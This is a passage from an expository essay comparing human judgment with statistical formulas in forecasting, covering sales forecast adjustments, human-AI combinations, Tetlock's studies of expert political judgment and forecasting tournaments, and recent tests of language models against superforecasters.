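People who forecast sales often adjust the forecasts that formulas produce. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Software produced a forecast for each product, and staff could then change it. Staff at the food company changed 91% of the forecasts. A drug company held 17 meetings a month to review its forecasts, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

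These forecasters often had broken-leg information, such as a planned promotion that the software did not account for. At the three companies other than the retailer, their changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. (The error is the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales.) Large changes usually helped, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make a large change only when they have a good reason, because they would have to answer for a large mistake.

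Reductions helped much more than increases. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, meaning actual sales were below the software's original forecast. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if the companies had allowed only reductions, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6.

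That figure may exaggerate the benefit, because percentage errors can be larger for forecasts that are too high than for those that are too low. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of zero has an error of 100%, but a forecast of 400 has an error of 300%. A few badly inflated forecasts can therefore dominate the average. But Fildes and Goodwin also found that the typical reduction helped more than the typical increase when they used the median error, which extreme cases hardly affect.

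When the retailer's staff increased a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would prevent a product from running out, not how much would sell. A forecaster might change 500 units to 550 for safety without expecting to sell 550. Some overrides in other fields may also look like bad predictions because the person was estimating something else.

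Few companies seem to keep the kind of record that Meehl wanted. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their company recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

### Combining the two predictions

In *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* (1993), Ilan Yaniv and Robin Hogarth argue that whether people or models predict more accurately depends on how much contextual information there is and who has it. This could explain why sales forecasters who know about a promotion can improve on the software's forecast, while psychologists usually can't improve on a formula that uses the same test scores they see. Combining the two predictions may also help, since each may draw on information the other lacks.

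In the 1990 study of managers' sales forecasts that Camerer cites, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch averaged the manager's forecast and the model's, weighting each 50%. Across five forecasting tasks, the average predicted better than either forecast alone.

As with averaging several clinicians, the gain depends on how much the forecasts differ. Suppose a manager's forecasts and a model's each correlate .60 with sales and .50 with each other. Their average correlates .69 with sales. If the forecasts correlated .90 with each other, the average would reach only .62, because the manager would add little new information. If the manager's forecasts correlated only .30 with sales (and still .50 with the model's), the average would reach .52, which is worse than the model alone. An equal mix therefore helps only if the person is nearly as accurate as the model or makes very different errors.

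Averaging the formula's forecast with a person's limits the damage from a bad override, because the forecast moves only halfway toward the person's opinion. But the average can be far off when the person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as Professor Glotz's broken leg. If the table gives him a 90% chance of going to the movies and a friend who knows about the leg gives him 0%, the average is still 45%.

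In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a test to identify in advance where a person's opinion is worth having. A researcher first groups cases that a set of models cannot distinguish. If an expert's predictions are still related to the outcomes within such a group, the expert must be using information the models lack or interpreting the same information better.

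They tried this on 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally accurate. All eight algorithms gave a positive result for 148 patients, nearly 30%. The rates that Alur and colleagues report imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The table shows what would have happened if each radiologist had been allowed to override the algorithms in this group.

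| Radiologist | Patients the radiologist cleared | Correctly cleared | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Second | 49 | 20 | 41% |
| Third | 15 | 8 | 53% |

Clearing patients at random would have been right 28% of the time, so all three radiologists saw something that the algorithms' answers did not reflect. But their overrides were right only about half the time, so letting them decide would hardly have changed the number of errors, and the second radiologist would have increased it. Missing a collapsed lung may also be worse than a false alarm, which would make these overrides harder to justify.

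The radiologists' opinions are more useful as evidence for a combined forecast. Without them, the best estimate for each of the 148 patients is a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. If the first radiologist agrees with the algorithms, the chance rises to 79%; otherwise it falls to 49%. A hospital could use that difference to decide which patients to examine again.

The study used the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, which may favor the three being tested if radiologists tend to make the same mistakes. The analysis also relies on the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and their underlying scores might have distinguished between some of the 148 patients.

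In a second test, people looked at photos of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best group of participants. But the participants' guesses helped distinguish between groups for which the model made similar predictions, so people who are less accurate than a model can still add useful information.

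### Teams of people and algorithms

In the largest review of such combinations, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Teams lost accuracy mainly on decision tasks, such as classifying images or forecasting demand.

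The combination tended to beat both the people and the AI when the people were more accurate to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, and slightly unfair to the teams. Even if a person and an AI system are equally accurate, one will score higher by luck in a small experiment, and the researchers then compare the team with that one. This luck probably accounts for only part of the shortfall, because it wouldn't explain why the results differed so much depending on whether the person or the AI system was better.

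Two reviews published since then examine adjustments that people made in their jobs, and neither is much more encouraging. In the 2025 review of offenders' risk levels, overrides made the rankings worse. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analyzes about 147,000 sales forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically made the forecasts more accurate and less biased for only slightly more than half of the products. A company with a few years of records could identify these products and stop adjusting forecasts for the others, although some products will have good records only by luck.

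## Forecasting political and economic events

Companies that forecast sales have years of records, and Burgess had data on 3,000 parolees, but nobody has a comparable set of past cases for predicting whether a particular ruler will fall this year. If formulas predict well because they estimate rates in groups of similar cases, they should lose their advantage where there is no obvious group, and experts who know the country should do better.

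### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing political experts and described the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). The participants made forecasts both inside and outside their fields.

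A typical question had three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether economic growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Some accounts of the study give a total of about 28,000 forecasts and others 82,361. The larger number probably counts each question's three ratings separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

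Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. One of his benchmarks was an imaginary chimpanzee that guesses at random, which amounts to giving each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance. The chimpanzee can't discriminate at all, but its calibration is perfect because exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time.

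*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert in Tetlock's study was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that the experts beat university students but did about as well as professionals forecasting outside their own fields. Popular accounts, such as one in the Journal of Accountancy, say the experts' forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than those of dart-throwing monkeys. Tetlock rejects this reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023).

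The average also combines two kinds of expert who performed differently. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Foxes did better than random guessing, while hedgehogs did worse. When a forecast failed, hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19% as much as probability theory required, compared with 59% for foxes.

Experts could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but they were overconfident, which can cancel much of the benefit of that knowledge. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* reports that about 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, while about 73% of their "sure things" did. Suppose an expert gives a 0% chance to a group of events, and 15% of them happen. The average squared error is 0.15, barely better than the chimp's 0.16. If the expert had said 15%, the error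 would have been 0.13.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the study was too hard on experts. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, he points out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that specialists would consider dumb, which are the ones they agree on. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he adds that the questions were too easy for the "chimp", meaning random guessing. Someone who knew nothing about an economy would struggle to come up with 1.75% and 3.25% as sensible dividing lines, but the questions supplied them. These objections are a good reason not to conclude that experts know nothing, but they don't defend experts in the comparison with simple rules, because the rules had to answer the same difficult questions.

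A rule that predicts more of the same needs only a record of the present or the recent past, not a table of similar cases. It did well against the experts partly because they expected too much change. Statistical models did much better than the experts or the simple rules, and beat even the foxes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, identifies these as autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Such models need a long series of numbers, which governments publish for inflation but not for the chance of a coup. The result therefore supports formulas much more strongly where good records exist than for one-off events.

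### Tournaments

Tetlock had not tried to make his experts as accurate as possible. He promised them anonymity to persuade wary professionals to take part, so their forecasts could neither help nor hurt their public reputations. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year contest between five university teams to see how accurate forecasters could become. The questions covered events such as naval clashes and changes of leadership, usually less than a year ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

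*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86% of days. Their squared error was 60% lower than that of a simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone. Training reduced errors by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Because the project assigned people to these conditions at random, the gains probably don't come from differences in talent.

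Talent also mattered. Each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them "superforecasters" and teamed them together. Unlike most studies of clinicians, the tournament lasted long enough to check whether the top scorers had just been lucky. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Being in elite teams probably helped them stay at the top, but across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated .65 with accuracy in the next.

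These results show that some people forecast much better than others, and that ordinary people can improve. They don't show that superforecasters would have beaten Tetlock's statistical models, because the project had no statistical forecasts for most of the questions. The questions also covered much shorter periods than many of Tetlock's earlier ones. In Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock says it is very hard for anyone to do much better than chance five years ahead, and that those who manage it don't beat simple extrapolation.

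Slow-moving events may be an exception. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small and their measure of expertise was crude. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a more recent contest about risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, in which specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

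### Formulas that combine people's forecasts

Mellers and colleagues argue that formulas are poorly suited to geopolitics. A hospital can observe thousands of psychiatric patients, but the Syrian civil war happened only once. Earlier civil wars are few and differ more from one another than patients with the same illness do. People may also disagree about the outcome, such as whether an uneasy truce counts as the end of a war. Events such as nuclear attacks are so rare that there is almost no data to fit a model to.

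Past cases are still useful. The project trained its forecasters to start from several groups of comparable events. When forecasters later noted which parts of the training they had used, this was the only part associated with significantly better forecasts. Unlike in Meehl's studies, a person had to choose the comparison and adjust for what was unusual about the case.

Formulas were most useful for combining people's forecasts. As with Goldberg's clinicians, averaging cancels some of the random error in single judgments. Suppose the best estimate of the risk of a coup is 20%, and four analysts put it at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The squared distances from 20% are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.045. The analysts' average forecast is 30%, and its squared distance is only 0.01. The second analyst's forecast was closer than the average forecast, but nobody could have known in advance which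 analyst to trust.

The remaining 0.01 is an error that the analysts share, because as a group they put the risk too high. Averaging can't remove it, even with more analysts like them. Mellers and colleagues cite an analysis in which averaging helped almost entirely by reducing random error, which also accounted for more than half of the benefit of training, teamwork and selection. The latter finding surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce biases such as overconfidence.

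A plain average can also be too close to 50%. Suppose a treaty seems equally likely to pass or fail, and two analysts each find a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the treaty will pass than if it will fail. Each analyst says 67%, and so does their average. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. The project's formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result away from 50% to correct for this. These steps reduced errors by about 35% compared with a plain average. If both analysts had read the same article, 67% would have been right, and moving it further from 50% would have made the forecast worse. For this reason, the project did not adjust the forecasts of superforecaster teams, whose members shared what they knew.

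This is close to the division of labor Dawes recommended, except that the rule combines whole forecasts instead of separate facts, so each person still has to combine many facts in their head.

Some researchers combine human forecasts with statistical ones. In one project, people predicted quantities such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi with the help of a model, and a formula weighted the two forecasts partly by their past accuracy. The combination was more accurate than people alone. In two contests on clinical trials of vaccines and treatments, a combination was more accurate than the statistical model alone. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021) reviewed 288 publications for *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* and concluded that whether people or models predict better depends largely on what data are available.

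### Language models against expert forecasters

Since 2024, researchers have also tested large language models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so that a model can't have seen the outcome in its training data. According to Epoch AI, one such test, ForecastBench, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. In an early report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which created ForecastBench, found that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

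By July 2026, AI systems had nearly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds no significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems, including one from the company Cassi AI. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with a win for the AI systems.

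Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but comparing people and systems on different questions is clearly weaker than comparing them on the same ones. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The scoring, however, favors the humans. A reader of the institute's earlier report pointed out that the human score is the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a single member's.

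The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Round | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
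| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so either team could be slightly better, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every AI system.

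A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1, so adding weaker forecasters to the best ten made the combined forecast much worse.

Simple rules are hard to beat here too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tests the rule of copying the current market price on the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets. The rule resembles Tetlock's "more of the same" in assuming that the probability won't change. None of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026 beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons, though the superforecasters' median and a Cassi system came close. Some language models had been using much the same rule. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated .994 with the market prices it was shown. Because a market price combines many people's judgments, the rule's success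 doesn't show that statistics predict better than people.

The AI systems are also very different from the formulas in Meehl's studies. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical one as a general-purpose language model that a program guides through a long research process. Burgess's table added up 21 facts, and anyone could check the total. A language model chooses what to read, weighs it without a fixed list of predictors, and may give a different answer if asked again. Such a system doesn't meet the definition of mechanical prediction unless its operators make it give the same answer every time. If language models overtake the best human forecasters, that won't be evidence about whether adding up a few facts predicts better than thinking a case over.
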